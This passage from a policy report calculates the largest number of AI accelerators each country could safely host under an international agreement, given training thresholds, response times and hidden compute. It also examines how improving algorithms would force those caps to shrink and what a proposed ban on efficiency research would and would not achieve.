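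Some hosts can also make accelerators, so they can keep adding new ones during the run. This matters more the longer other states take to respond. Suppose a factory produces 100 H100-equivalents a day and the host installs them at once. They would complete about a fifth of a 10^24 run after 7 days and the whole run after about 15 days, without any seized accelerators (this report's arithmetic). Immediate installation is unrealistic, but 100 a day is a small output. For a stock of 15.7 million to grow tenfold in two years, as in the 2025 forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite, factories worldwide would have to add an average of about 190,000 a day (this report's arithmetic).

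Most countries have no accelerator factory, and those that do usually depend on foreign suppliers. Two or three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, so other states could cut off new supplies, but not memory a country has already stockpiled. In the few countries that can make accelerators, inspectors would have to monitor the factories and the finished chips awaiting shipment, and count both against the country's share.

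## The largest safe share and the number of hosts

Once the parties have chosen a threshold and estimated the response time and the host's hidden compute, they can calculate the largest safe share. The problem is that dividing the world's accelerators by that share often gives more hosts than there are countries.

### Deriving the cap

Suppose a host seizes n H100-equivalents from the pool and adds H hidden ones. Each performs r FLOP per day, so together they perform (n + H) × r. Other states stop the run R days after the seizure, but the host spends the first S days getting started and computes only for the remaining R − S. By the time it has to stop, it has completed

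(n + H) × r × (R − S)

The share is safe if this total is below the threshold, T. Since nobody knows T or R precisely, the parties might want a margin. A safety factor, k, provides one by requiring the total to stay below T ÷ k. Solving for n gives the cap:

cap = T ÷ (k × r × (R − S)) − H

T is the number of FLOP the host still has to do, so it is smaller if the host starts from an existing model. The daily rate, r, is 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP, based on the MIRI draft's assumption of 8-bit training at 50% utilisation. A host limited to 16-bit training would have half the rate and could safely hold twice as many accelerators. R is between 7 and 90 days for most hosts, judging by the draft's deadlines and past disputes over nuclear sites. The safety factor is the only term the parties can choose freely.

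For example, the threshold might be 10^26 FLOP, with a response time of 30 days, a start-up delay of 2 days, a safety factor of 2 and 5,000 hidden H100-equivalents. The host then computes for 28 days. One H100-equivalent performs about 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP in that time, so about 41,800 would reach the threshold. The safety factor halves this to 20,900, and subtracting the hidden ones leaves a cap of 15,900. This cap and all the caps, host numbers and pool sizes below are this report's own calculations.

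The safety factor applies to the seized and hidden accelerators together, but the parties can reduce only the seized ones, so doubling the factor to 4 in this example cuts the cap by two-thirds, from 15,900 to about 5,400. Doubling it also does little to protect the parties if they have badly underestimated H. If the host had 50,000 hidden accelerators instead of 5,000, it could reach the threshold within the 28 days even with no share of the pool. A high estimate of H is therefore a better precaution than a large safety factor.

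### When the cap is zero and when there is no limit

If the host's hidden compute is enough to finish the run alone, the formula gives a negative number and the cap is zero. At 10^24 FLOP and 30 days, this happens with about 390 hidden accelerators. The cap also approaches zero as R grows, or as an approved run on the host's territory nears completion, which shrinks T.

At the other extreme, R is less than S and training sets no limit on the host's share. A remote shut-off that worked within minutes would have this effect. The formula gives a negative number here too, because R − S is negative, but that does not mean the cap is zero.

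Relying on a response that only just beats the delay would be risky. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a 7-day response and a 6-day delay, the host has one day to compute and the cap is 1.17 million accelerators. If the host needed only 3 days to start, the safe number would have been 292,000, and if it could start at once, 167,000. A host can practise its preparations in secret, and the other states would not learn how quickly it could start until after the seizure.

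### Caps for four thresholds and four response times

The table gives the cap for each host in H100-equivalents, assuming no start-up delay, no hidden compute and a safety factor of one. Each cap is therefore an upper limit for a host that trains from scratch, starting on the first day.

| Threshold (FLOP) | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,670 | 390 | 130 | 32 |
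| 10^25 | 16,700 | 3,900 | 1,300 | 320 |
| 10^26 | 167,000 | 39,000 | 13,000 | 3,200 |
| 10^27 | 1,670,000 | 390,000 | 130,000 | 32,000 |

The last column is for parties that would rely on sanctions. There seems to be no published table of country caps to compare these with.

Under the MIRI draft's own threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a country that others could stop within 30 days could host only 390 accelerators, or about 49 eight-accelerator servers. If the response took a year, the cap would be 32, only twice the size of a cluster that the draft would leave unregistered. Scher and colleagues did not intend their threshold for setting such caps, and they would let data centres of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are. The threshold is compatible with that allowance only if seizure is very unlikely or the response takes about a day, since 10,000 accelerators need 1.2 days to reach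 10^24 FLOP.

At 10^26 FLOP, where California's law begins to apply, the caps are a hundred times higher but still small next to modern data centres. Epoch AI puts the largest single site at 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025, and finds that the record has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The largest site in August 2024 already held six times the 90-day cap for a whole country.

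China's sites are smaller. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. SpaceX's AI division, formerly xAI, was aiming to expand Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If it has done so, Horinger has roughly 100,000, which is below the 10^26 cap for a 7-day response but more than twice the cap for a 30-day response.

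### How hidden compute and seized weights lower a cap

The caps in the table above are too high for any host that has hidden accelerators or a model to build on. The table below starts from the cap of 39,000 accelerators, which is for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a response in 30 days, and changes one or two assumptions at a time. For seized weights, it assumes that a tenth of the work remains, because the MIRI draft's limit on further training is a tenth of its limit on training from scratch.

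| Situation of the host | Cap (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|
| Starts from nothing, no hidden compute | 39,000 |
| 1,000 hidden accelerators | 38,000 |
| 10,000 hidden accelerators | 29,000 |
| Seizes a half-finished run | 19,500 |
| Seizes an existing model's weights | 3,900 |
| Seizes weights, 1,000 hidden accelerators | 2,900 |
| Seizes weights, 10,000 hidden accelerators | 0 |

Seized weights lower the safe cap far more than hidden compute alone does. They also make hidden compute more important, because 10,000 hidden accelerators, which lower the original cap by a quarter, are more than enough to finish the shorter run on their own. MIRI thinks inspectors would probably find a hidden cluster of 10,000 accelerators but might miss one of 1,000.

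Hidden accelerators also matter more when the threshold is low. A thousand of them barely change the caps at 10^26 FLOP, but at 10^24 FLOP they reduce the 7-day cap from 1,670 accelerators to 670 and the caps for all longer periods to zero. Parties that choose a cautious threshold therefore have to search much more thoroughly for hidden accelerators.

Most hosts could build on a model with public weights. If that model leaves only a tenth of the training work to do, the effect is the same as moving up one row in the table of caps. A party that considers 10^26 FLOP dangerous when training from scratch, and 10^25 dangerous on top of an existing model, should use the 10^25 row.

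The best evidence on how much hidden compute a country might have comes from chip smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's total. It made one estimate from allegations about chips leaving legitimate supply chains and another from the resale market within China, and their ranges largely overlapped. Trade records also suggest smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

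If all 660,000 stayed outside the pool, China's cap would be zero in every column at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^27, it would be about 1 million for a 7-day response and zero for longer responses. That assumption is probably too pessimistic. The smugglers evaded American export controls, and the Chinese government may know quite well where the chips are. If it joined an agreement in good faith, it could register most of them. But even if it registered 90%, the remaining 66,000 would reduce the 10^26 cap to about 101,000 for a 7-day response and to zero for a 30-day response.

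### The world's accelerators and where they are

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Data centres take time to install new chips, so probably only 12 to 16 million were running. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million. The 15.7 million quoted above for late 2025 is close to Epoch AI's figure for sales up to September 2025.

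Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on the same research, dates that growth from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. Manufacturers had sold about 12 million H100-equivalents by the middle of 2025, so they had sold about 31 million by the middle of 2026.

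This number is rough. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central estimate. The dataset counts chips delivered to customers, whether or not they are running, and does not subtract those that have worn out. It measures H100-equivalents by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the MIRI draft uses 16-bit. This usually makes little difference, because most chips run about twice as fast when the numbers are half as long.

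Seizure depends on where the accelerators are, and most are in the United States. Epoch AI traced them using customs records and production data and found that 72% of the computing power supplied since 2022 ended up there and about 10% in China, including chips China made itself. Applied to 31 million, those shares imply about 22 million in the United States, 3 million in China and 5.6 million in all other countries together.

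The American share of new computing power was between 60% and 63% each year from 2022 to 2024, then rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*.

The Chinese figure is less certain. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treats the figures for Chinese clusters as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems. In Epoch AI's earlier count of known clusters, from May 2025, China had 15% of the total and the United States about three-quarters.

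ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up legal imports, smuggled chips, domestic production and foreign chips that Chinese companies use remotely, and got about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate ChinaTalk article estimated how much China's AI services need and got the same total. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second estimate assumes that only 20% of China's accelerators are working at any moment, and changing that by one percentage point moves the total by about 186,000. ChinaTalk claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

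Chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are on Malaysian territory, so they count towards Malaysia's share. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it, since many are available through cloud services. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, but the government that could seize a machine is the one whose police can reach the building. Counting chips by location gives an agreement some flexibility, because a country could use and own far more accelerators than it hosted.

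### How many hosts a pool needs

The number of equal hosts needed is the size of the pool divided by the cap. A pool of 10 million H100-equivalents, about a third of the stock in mid-2026, would need this many:

| Threshold (FLOP) | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 6,000 | 26,000 | 77,000 | 312,000 |
| 10^25 | 600 | 2,600 | 7,700 | 31,000 |
| 10^26 | 60 | 260 | 770 | 3,100 |
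| 10^27 | 6 | 26 | 77 | 310 |

The United Nations has 193 member states, enough to host the pool in only four of these sixteen cases. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day response, the pool needs about 770 hosts, four times the number of member states. With the draft's threshold of 10^24, it needs far more hosts than there are countries.

A smaller set of hosts is more realistic. Twenty hosts with a cap of 13,000 accelerators each could safely hold at most 260,000, less than 1% of the accelerators sold by mid-2026. If the other states could always respond within 7 days, they could safely hold about 3.3 million.

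Neither amount would support AI services at their present scale. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk calculates that running AI models for all of China's users takes at least 431,000, given that even busy chips work only about 55% of the time. A pool of 260,000 would therefore be too small for China alone.

Governments could reduce the capacity they need by giving priority to certain uses. The five best-resourced AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably had less than half of the world's operating capacity at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to other work, such as choosing which social media posts and advertisements to show people. But even half of the 16 million accelerators that may have been running then would need about 600 hosts, if each host had to be too small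 to perform 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

Choosing the right chips might help more. A chip's arithmetic speed determines how fast it adds up FLOP towards a dangerous training run, while its capacity to run AI agents also depends heavily on its memory and its links to other chips. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its main line since 2025, supplied about 73% of the world's estimated capacity to run agents in mid-2026 but only 50% of the world's computing power. If the parties kept those chips and scrapped the rest, they would halve the number of hosts needed and lose only about a quarter of the capacity to run agents. However, these capacity estimates come from specifications, and when Epoch AI tested one Blackwell system with a real model, the system delivered about half the predicted output.

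Storing surplus accelerators would not help, because a host could seize the warehouse too and would then only have to install them, as critics feared Iran would do with its spare centrifuges. Every accelerator is in some country, so the parties would have to destroy or permanently disable any that did not fit under the caps. With twenty hosts, a 90-day response and a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP, that would be more than 99% of the world's stock.

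The number of hosts needed rises each year as more chips are produced. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts Broadcom's shipments of Google TPUs at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Holding those chips would take about 154 hosts, each capped at 13,000. If the pool grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock did, the number of hosts needed would rise from 770 to 2,000 after one year. A fixed set of hosts can work only if the parties also limit production, as the MIRI draft would allow.

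### What more hosts, faster responses and higher thresholds would buy

Spreading the accelerators among countries is enough by itself only if the pool is small, the threshold is high or other states respond quickly. The table starts from twenty hosts, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day response, and shows what each change would add.

| Change | Largest safe pool (H100-equivalents) | Share of mid-2026 stock |
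|---|---|---|
| None | 260,000 | 0.8% |
| 40 hosts | 520,000 | 1.7% |
| Response in 30 days | 780,000 | 2.5% |
| 193 hosts | 2.5 million | 8% |
| Threshold of 10^27 | 2.6 million | 8% |
| Response in 7 days | 3.3 million | 11% |
| Response in 7 days, start-up delay of 5 days | 11.7 million | 37% |
| Response in 7 days, threshold of 10^27 | 33.4 million | more than 100% |

Adding hosts is the least effective way to enlarge the pool. Doubling their number only doubles the pool, and each new host needs a data centre, inspectors and a government that the others trust. Electricity would be manageable. OpenAI ran its 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, a host with 13,000 would need roughly 15 megawatts. One with 167,000 would need nearly 190, which is a lot for a small country.

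Each extra host is also another government that might seize its share. Suppose that any host has a 1% chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. With twenty hosts, the chance of at least one seizure in a year is about 18%. With 770 it is more than 99%. The 1% is only an illustration, and a smaller share is less tempting to seize. But other states would have to repeat the same fast response after each seizure, and a cap is useful only if they succeed every time. Hosts that acted together would combine their shares, so a cap that is safe against one government might not be safe against an alliance.

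A faster response increases the safe share much more. Cutting the response time from 90 days to 7 allows about 13 times as many accelerators and, unlike a higher threshold, doesn't require anyone to accept a greater risk from the finished model. It does require advance agreement and ready forces, or a remote shut-off that the host can't disable.

In the row with a start-up delay, every host needs at least 5 days to start training, so a 7-day response would leave it 2 days to train, and twenty hosts could hold the whole illustrative pool of 10 million. The safety of these shares would depend on that delay, which slow cables might not guarantee and none of the parties could fully test. A host that found a way to start on the first day could finish the run in 2 days with its 585,000 accelerators.

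The threshold is easy to change, but it is worth raising only if there is good evidence for a higher number, because it is an estimate of how much training is dangerous. No such evidence exists yet. If a dangerous model takes 10^26 FLOP, a threshold of 10^27 would let each of the twenty hosts hold 130,000 accelerators and finish that model in 9 days.

A small pool is the only condition the parties could create with tools they already have, by scrapping accelerators, but doing so would hurt everyone who uses AI. These comparisons suggest that governments should first shorten the response time, because that makes any pool safer at any threshold, and then keep the pool as small as its users can tolerate.

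### Unequal hosts and the two largest holders

These totals assume that every host has the same share. If the shares are unequal, a safe average does not make every host's share safe. Suppose one of the twenty hosts holds 50,000 of the 260,000 accelerators and the other nineteen hold about 11,000 each. The largest host can then reach 10^26 FLOP in 23 days, long before a 90-day response.

The present distribution is far more lopsided than that. The United States, with 22 million H100-equivalents, could in principle reach 10^26 FLOP in just over an hour, and China, with 3 million, could do so in about 9 hours. No developer could spread such a short run over that many chips without large efficiency losses. But even if the American government used only one accelerator in twenty, it would finish in about a day.

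If the parties kept today's proportions and shrank the pool until every share was safe, the American share would set the limit because it is the largest. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a period of 90 days, that share could be at most 13,000 accelerators, so the world could keep only about 18,000. The United States would have to give up more than 99.9% of the accelerators it hosts.

Equal caps would also be wrong if some hosts are harder to stop than others. Each host should have its own cap, calculated from its response time and hidden compute, and the largest safe pool is the sum of those caps. Suppose other states could stop eighteen of the twenty hosts within 30 days but would need 90 days to stop the United States or China. The eighteen could hold 39,000 each, and the United States and China 13,000 each, for a total of about 727,000.

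The two powers would then host under 4% of the pool, compared with about 82% of the world's accelerators now. Ninety days is also a generous assumption for them. If nobody would ever use force against one of them, that power's cap is zero.

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to agree to this. Their companies could still own the accelerators and use them remotely, but each government would depend on foreign hosts for a technology it considers vital to its security. The 1946 plan for atomic energy would have required something similar of the United States, but with the reassurance that American plants would stay where they were during the transition. A government asked to ship its accelerators abroad would not have that reassurance, and the foreign hosts might be friendly to its rival.

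A less ambitious agreement could apply caps only to countries other than the United States and China. These countries have far fewer accelerators, 5.6 million in total. Spreading them equally would take about 144 hosts for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 30-day response, or 34 hosts for a 7-day response. The 7-day case is plausible, since most of these countries have no nuclear weapons and two much stronger powers would share an interest in stopping them. The United States and China could still finish a dangerous run within hours, so each would have to rely on deterring the other.

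## How fast caps must fall as algorithms improve

A host limited to 13,000 accelerators needs 90 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. This limit protects other states only while a dangerous model takes that many FLOP to train. Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation, so a cap that was safe when the parties agreed to it can become too high even if no one adds chips.

Algorithmic efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given number of FLOP. If a new method produces a model as good as last year's with a third of the FLOP, efficiency has tripled, and a host using that method is as dangerous as one using the old method with three times as many accelerators. Efficiency improves through better model designs, training procedures and training data.

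### How researchers measure the gain

Researchers need to know how many FLOP each model's training took, how capable the model is, and when it came out. The FLOP count is usually an outsider's estimate. Capability is hard to compare across models because strong models soon score nearly 100% on an old test, and weak models score nearly zero on a new one.

Researchers have two main methods for measuring algorithmic progress. They can pick a level of capability and track the fewest FLOP anyone has used to reach it, or they can fit a statistical model that relates capability to FLOP and release date.

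*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) takes a statistical approach, using the results of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. It fits a scaling law in which each year of progress has the same effect as a bigger model and more data. The FLOP needed for a given accuracy halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which is the source of the common figure that algorithms improve threefold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, and its data end before companies began selling models that reason at length.

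Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the outdated tests by putting 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, 0.168 on average, comes from comparing models within each of three of Meta's Llama families, because models in one family share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the FLOP needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

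That sixfold figure depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues trust the Llama 3.1 result least but had no strong reason to exclude it. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, they got about 9.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher, applies the simpler method to models from 2023 to 2025. It uses FLOP estimates from Epoch AI and scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that averages ten tests into one index. For each score level, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the fewest FLOP so far. Across levels, the median fall in FLOP was 16-fold per year, and an average weighted by Scher's own judgement was 57-fold.

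Some of those lines rest on very few models, and one gave an implausible 30,000-fold a year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two models trained with unusually large amounts of compute, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, drove the result. Scher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold a year and an unchanged median of 16-fold. The commenter withdrew the claim but still preferred the median. Both then forecast how many FLOP it would take by September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model that had needed 3.8 × 10^24 a year earlier. Scher expected a 20-fold fall and the commenter about 13-fold. Nobody seems to have published a check of either forecast.

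The newest review, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, including gains from post-training. Anson Ho, who wrote it and also led the two studies above, calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says the guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in FLOP | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64×, recalculated with later data |
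| Ho and colleagues (2025) | most capable models | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | models with the best algorithms | 9× | 3–40× |
| Epoch AI (2026) | all training | 10× | 2–50× |
| MIRI (2025), median | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | no range given |
| MIRI (2025), weighted average | catching up, 2023–2025 | 57× | no range given |

Scher's overall guess for catching up was 20-fold, with a range of 2 to 200.

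### Which estimate fits a host

Much of the spread comes from distillation. A small model that learns from a stronger model's output needs very little compute to reach a given level of capability, and researchers usually count only the small model's own FLOP. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main estimate. Scher included them, reasoning that developers will in practice use existing models to train new ones.

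Scher's method also counts only the FLOP used in training, so it understates the compute used by models that reason for a long time before answering. Newer models may do well partly because developers trained them for the tests. Both effects would make the catch-up figures too high. Ho and colleagues (2024) left out all gains from post-training, which would make their estimate too low. Agreement between estimates can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published figures that are all close to threefold a year and finds that they describe quite different things, one of them the cost of running models.

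A host may want to do something that other countries can already do, such as build a model with strong hacking skills. It knows that the goal is reachable, may know roughly how others reached it, and can train on the output of existing models. The catch-up estimates describe this case, and the median of 16 seems safer to use than 57, which depends on subjective weights and a few odd models.

A host trying to build a model more capable than any existing one has no stronger model to learn from, so the estimates of 6 to 10 fit better. Scher and colleagues fear this case most, since nobody has yet built a superintelligence to catch up with.

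Parties that have already lowered the threshold tenfold because the host holds an existing model's weights should not also apply the full 16-fold yearly fall. Part of that fall comes from building on existing models, so it would be counted twice.

### The falling cap

If the FLOP needed for a dangerous model fall by a factor g each year, the cap has to fall by the same factor. With no hidden compute,

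cap after t years = cap today ÷ g^t

The table starts from the cap of 13,000 accelerators for a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a 90-day response. That cap and the other caps and times below are this report's calculations.

| Yearly factor | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until the cap is 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4,300 | 1,400 | 480 | 6.1 |
| 6× | 2,200 | 360 | 60 | 3.7 |
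| 10× | 1,300 | 130 | 13 | 2.9 |
| 16× | 810 | 51 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 60× | 220 | 4 | 0 | 1.6 |

Once the cap has fallen to 16, a whole country may hold no more accelerators than any company could own without registering them under the MIRI draft.

Hidden accelerators make the cap reach zero sooner, because their number does not fall. If the host has 1,000 of them, its cap starts at 12,000 and reaches zero in 2.3 years when algorithms improve threefold a year, or in 11 months when they improve 16-fold a year.

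If the parties leave the cap at 13,000, the breakout time shrinks. With algorithms improving threefold a year, it drops from 90 days to 30 after one year and 10 after two. After two years it is two and a half days at a sixfold rate and about eight hours at a 16-fold rate. At those two rates, a response that takes 90 days, or even 7, would come too late.

The parties could also keep the pool at its present size and spread it among more hosts. If algorithms improve threefold a year, twenty hosts sharing 260,000 accelerators would have to become 60 after one year and 180 after two, nearly as many as there are countries in the United Nations. At a sixfold rate, they would have to become 720 after two years. If the pool also grew 2.6-fold a year, as the world's stock of accelerators recently did, even the threefold rate would require 156 hosts after one year.

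The threshold for registering clusters must also fall. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks to a third of its size each year, so a threshold of sixteen H100s would fall to fewer than two after two years. They expect ordinary consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if the trend continues, and they think governments should not monitor those even if they could. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), an earlier proposal for a single international AI laboratory, also concedes that limits on computation work in the short term, until large gains in efficiency force an adjustment, and might stop being viable once advanced models become small and cheap.

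The small caps in the table are the least reliable. The cap of 16 is based on the assumption that a host could train a dangerous model with about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 10^26 today. Ho and colleagues (2024) warn against this kind of extrapolation. Their trend implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, but they did not observe a gain that large directly, and they found no compelling evidence that modern methods let a tiny model match a huge one.

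### Sudden jumps

Algorithms improve less evenly than yearly averages suggest. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate that the transformer, a 2017 model design that nearly all language models now use, cut the FLOP needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 7.2, with an uncertainty range of 3.3 to 45.7. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives a factor of 10 to 50 for large models. At the average pace, a 7.2-fold gain would take nearly two years.

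Another algorithmic advance as large as the transformer would require cutting a cap of 13,000 accelerators to 1,800 as soon as a host could use it. A host that kept all 13,000 could finish the training run in 12.5 days instead of 90. For a gain at the top of the range, the cap would have to fall to 280, and a host that kept all 13,000 could finish in two days.

Scher and colleagues consider jumps more dangerous than steady progress because they may come with little warning. With steady progress, the parties can at least see the agreement becoming unstable. After a jump, every host would have to give up about 86% of its accelerators at once, and any that delayed would be a threat until they complied.

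Such jumps are rare, but there have been two in about seven years. The second was the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024, which, according to a 2025 article in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* collection, was as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some tests.

The parties could prepare by using a safety factor of 7 from the start, which would limit each of twenty hosts to about 1,800 accelerators and the whole pool to 36,000. That is a large sacrifice to protect against an event that might not happen for a decade. But with a smaller factor, the next big discovery would make the cap unsafe.

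### Methods the other parties do not know about

The parties can adjust the caps only for the progress they can see. Their estimates come mostly from models whose size somebody has worked out, and the leading companies keep many of their methods secret. In the February 2026 review, Ho concedes that his 2024 study made the clearly false assumption that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have led the study to overestimate the growth rate by as much as a factor of nine, or to underestimate it.

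The worst case for a cap is a host whose methods are ahead of everyone else's. If they are a year ahead and efficiency rises 16-fold a year, a host with 13,000 accelerators could finish a training run in under six days when others expect it to take 90. With the same lead, the run would take 30 days if efficiency rises threefold a year.

A secret training method can matter more than a secret warehouse of chips, because it multiplies what a host can do with all its computing power, including any chips it seizes, while hidden chips only add to the total. Inspectors can look for a warehouse by its electricity use, but a method might be a few pages of notes and some code.

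Finding such methods may take little hardware. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much computation their inventors had used. A limit of eight H100s would still have allowed half of them. Eight H100s is half the size of the largest unregistered cluster under the MIRI draft, so a government could do much of this research without breaking the registration rule. The other half needed more, and the requirements of the most demanding innovations have doubled each year, so limits on hardware would probably slow a secret programme somewhat.

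### AI systems that do the research

All the rates so far describe progress made mostly by people. If AI systems could do the research themselves, better systems might design still better ones, and efficiency could rise much faster. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, calls this a software intelligence explosion. It points out that hardware limits would then no longer stop AI from becoming very powerful very quickly, and that rules adequate at first could soon be insufficient.

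Ho gives about a 15% chance that algorithmic efficiency would rise roughly 100,000-fold in a year once AI research is automated. To offset that gain, a cap of 13,000 accelerators would have to fall to less than one.

The dispute depends on the returns to research. If doubling all the research ever done more than doubles efficiency, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. If it less than doubles efficiency, progress slows down. Some published estimates are above that threshold and others are below it. Many of them assume that efficiency has been rising threefold a year, and Ho thinks that correcting this to tenfold would raise the estimated returns several times over.

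Ho nevertheless leans against an explosion, because those estimates ignore how much past progress depended on ever larger training runs. Researchers can judge some ideas only in a large run, so those without big clusters could not tell which ones work. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell added that even millions of virtual researchers would have to divide up the work, coordinate it and combine the results, which might limit their speed.

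There is still little evidence from real companies on how much AI speeds up research. Epoch AI studied code contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In the second quarter of 2025, contributors merged code that would normally take very high effort on about 2% of their working days. A year later, they did so on about 8%. This suggests that AI is speeding up programming, which is only one part of research.

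The pool's accelerators would keep running existing models, and a host could use those models for algorithm research before it started training. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that the models available then were not obviously capable of advancing the creation of superintelligence. Developers have since released much stronger models, and an agreement that began after their release would let those keep running too. If ten days of such research halved the FLOP a host needed, the host would finish training after 55 days, including the research, instead of 90.

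### Banning the research

The MIRI draft would try to stop algorithms from becoming more efficient by banning the research that makes them so. Scher and colleagues write that they are not excited about this and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is unavoidable because capability grows with both computation and algorithms, and limiting only one would let the other keep improving. They worry about steady progress and sudden jumps, and also about entirely different approaches to AI that might need far less computation.

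The ban would cover four kinds of work:

- training methods that would greatly raise the capability of general AI or greatly cut the computation it needs
- ways of training across scattered sites that could evade monitoring
- better manufacturing of AI chips
- better designs for AI chips

A division of the coalition's technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Governments could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited work, or help anyone else do it. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

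The ban would do more than protect the threshold. Its rule against scattered training would help keep separate sites from working together efficiently, and its two rules on chips would limit how much computing power a host's own factories could add.

To enforce the ban, governments would rely on intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that approved training runs used only permitted methods, and a new technique in one would be evidence of illegal research.

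That last check has a gap, because a government saving a secret method for a seizure would never use it in an approved run. The other parties would have to learn of the method from the researchers, and a state planning a seizure has strong means of keeping them quiet. Barnett's finding on small experiments makes the gap worse.

A ban on algorithms may also miss much of the progress. Ho suspects that most recent gains came from better data, and notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025. In setting its thresholds, MIRI wrote that the draft would limit improvements in data only "to some extent". People could still collect and clean data for permitted uses, and some of it would probably also help train a general model.

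Critics also worry that governments would abuse the power to track researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that the draft could be misused, but argue that the present course is worse because a handful of people might come to control a superintelligence. They note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, and they propose narrow legal authority and transparency as safeguards. Their comparison of the two risks is persuasive only to someone who already thinks superintelligence is likely. To anyone who doubts that, the ban has a definite drawback and an uncertain benefit.

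If the ban failed completely, caps would have to fall at the rates in the table above, and within a few years no country could safely host anything useful. A government that accepts caps but rejects any limit on research should therefore expect the caps to work only briefly.

### How much a halt would slow progress by itself

Progress might slow even without a perfect ban, because an agreement would also stop training runs from growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested how the gain from a new method changes with run size by comparing the transformer with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the curves to 10^23 FLOP gave a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

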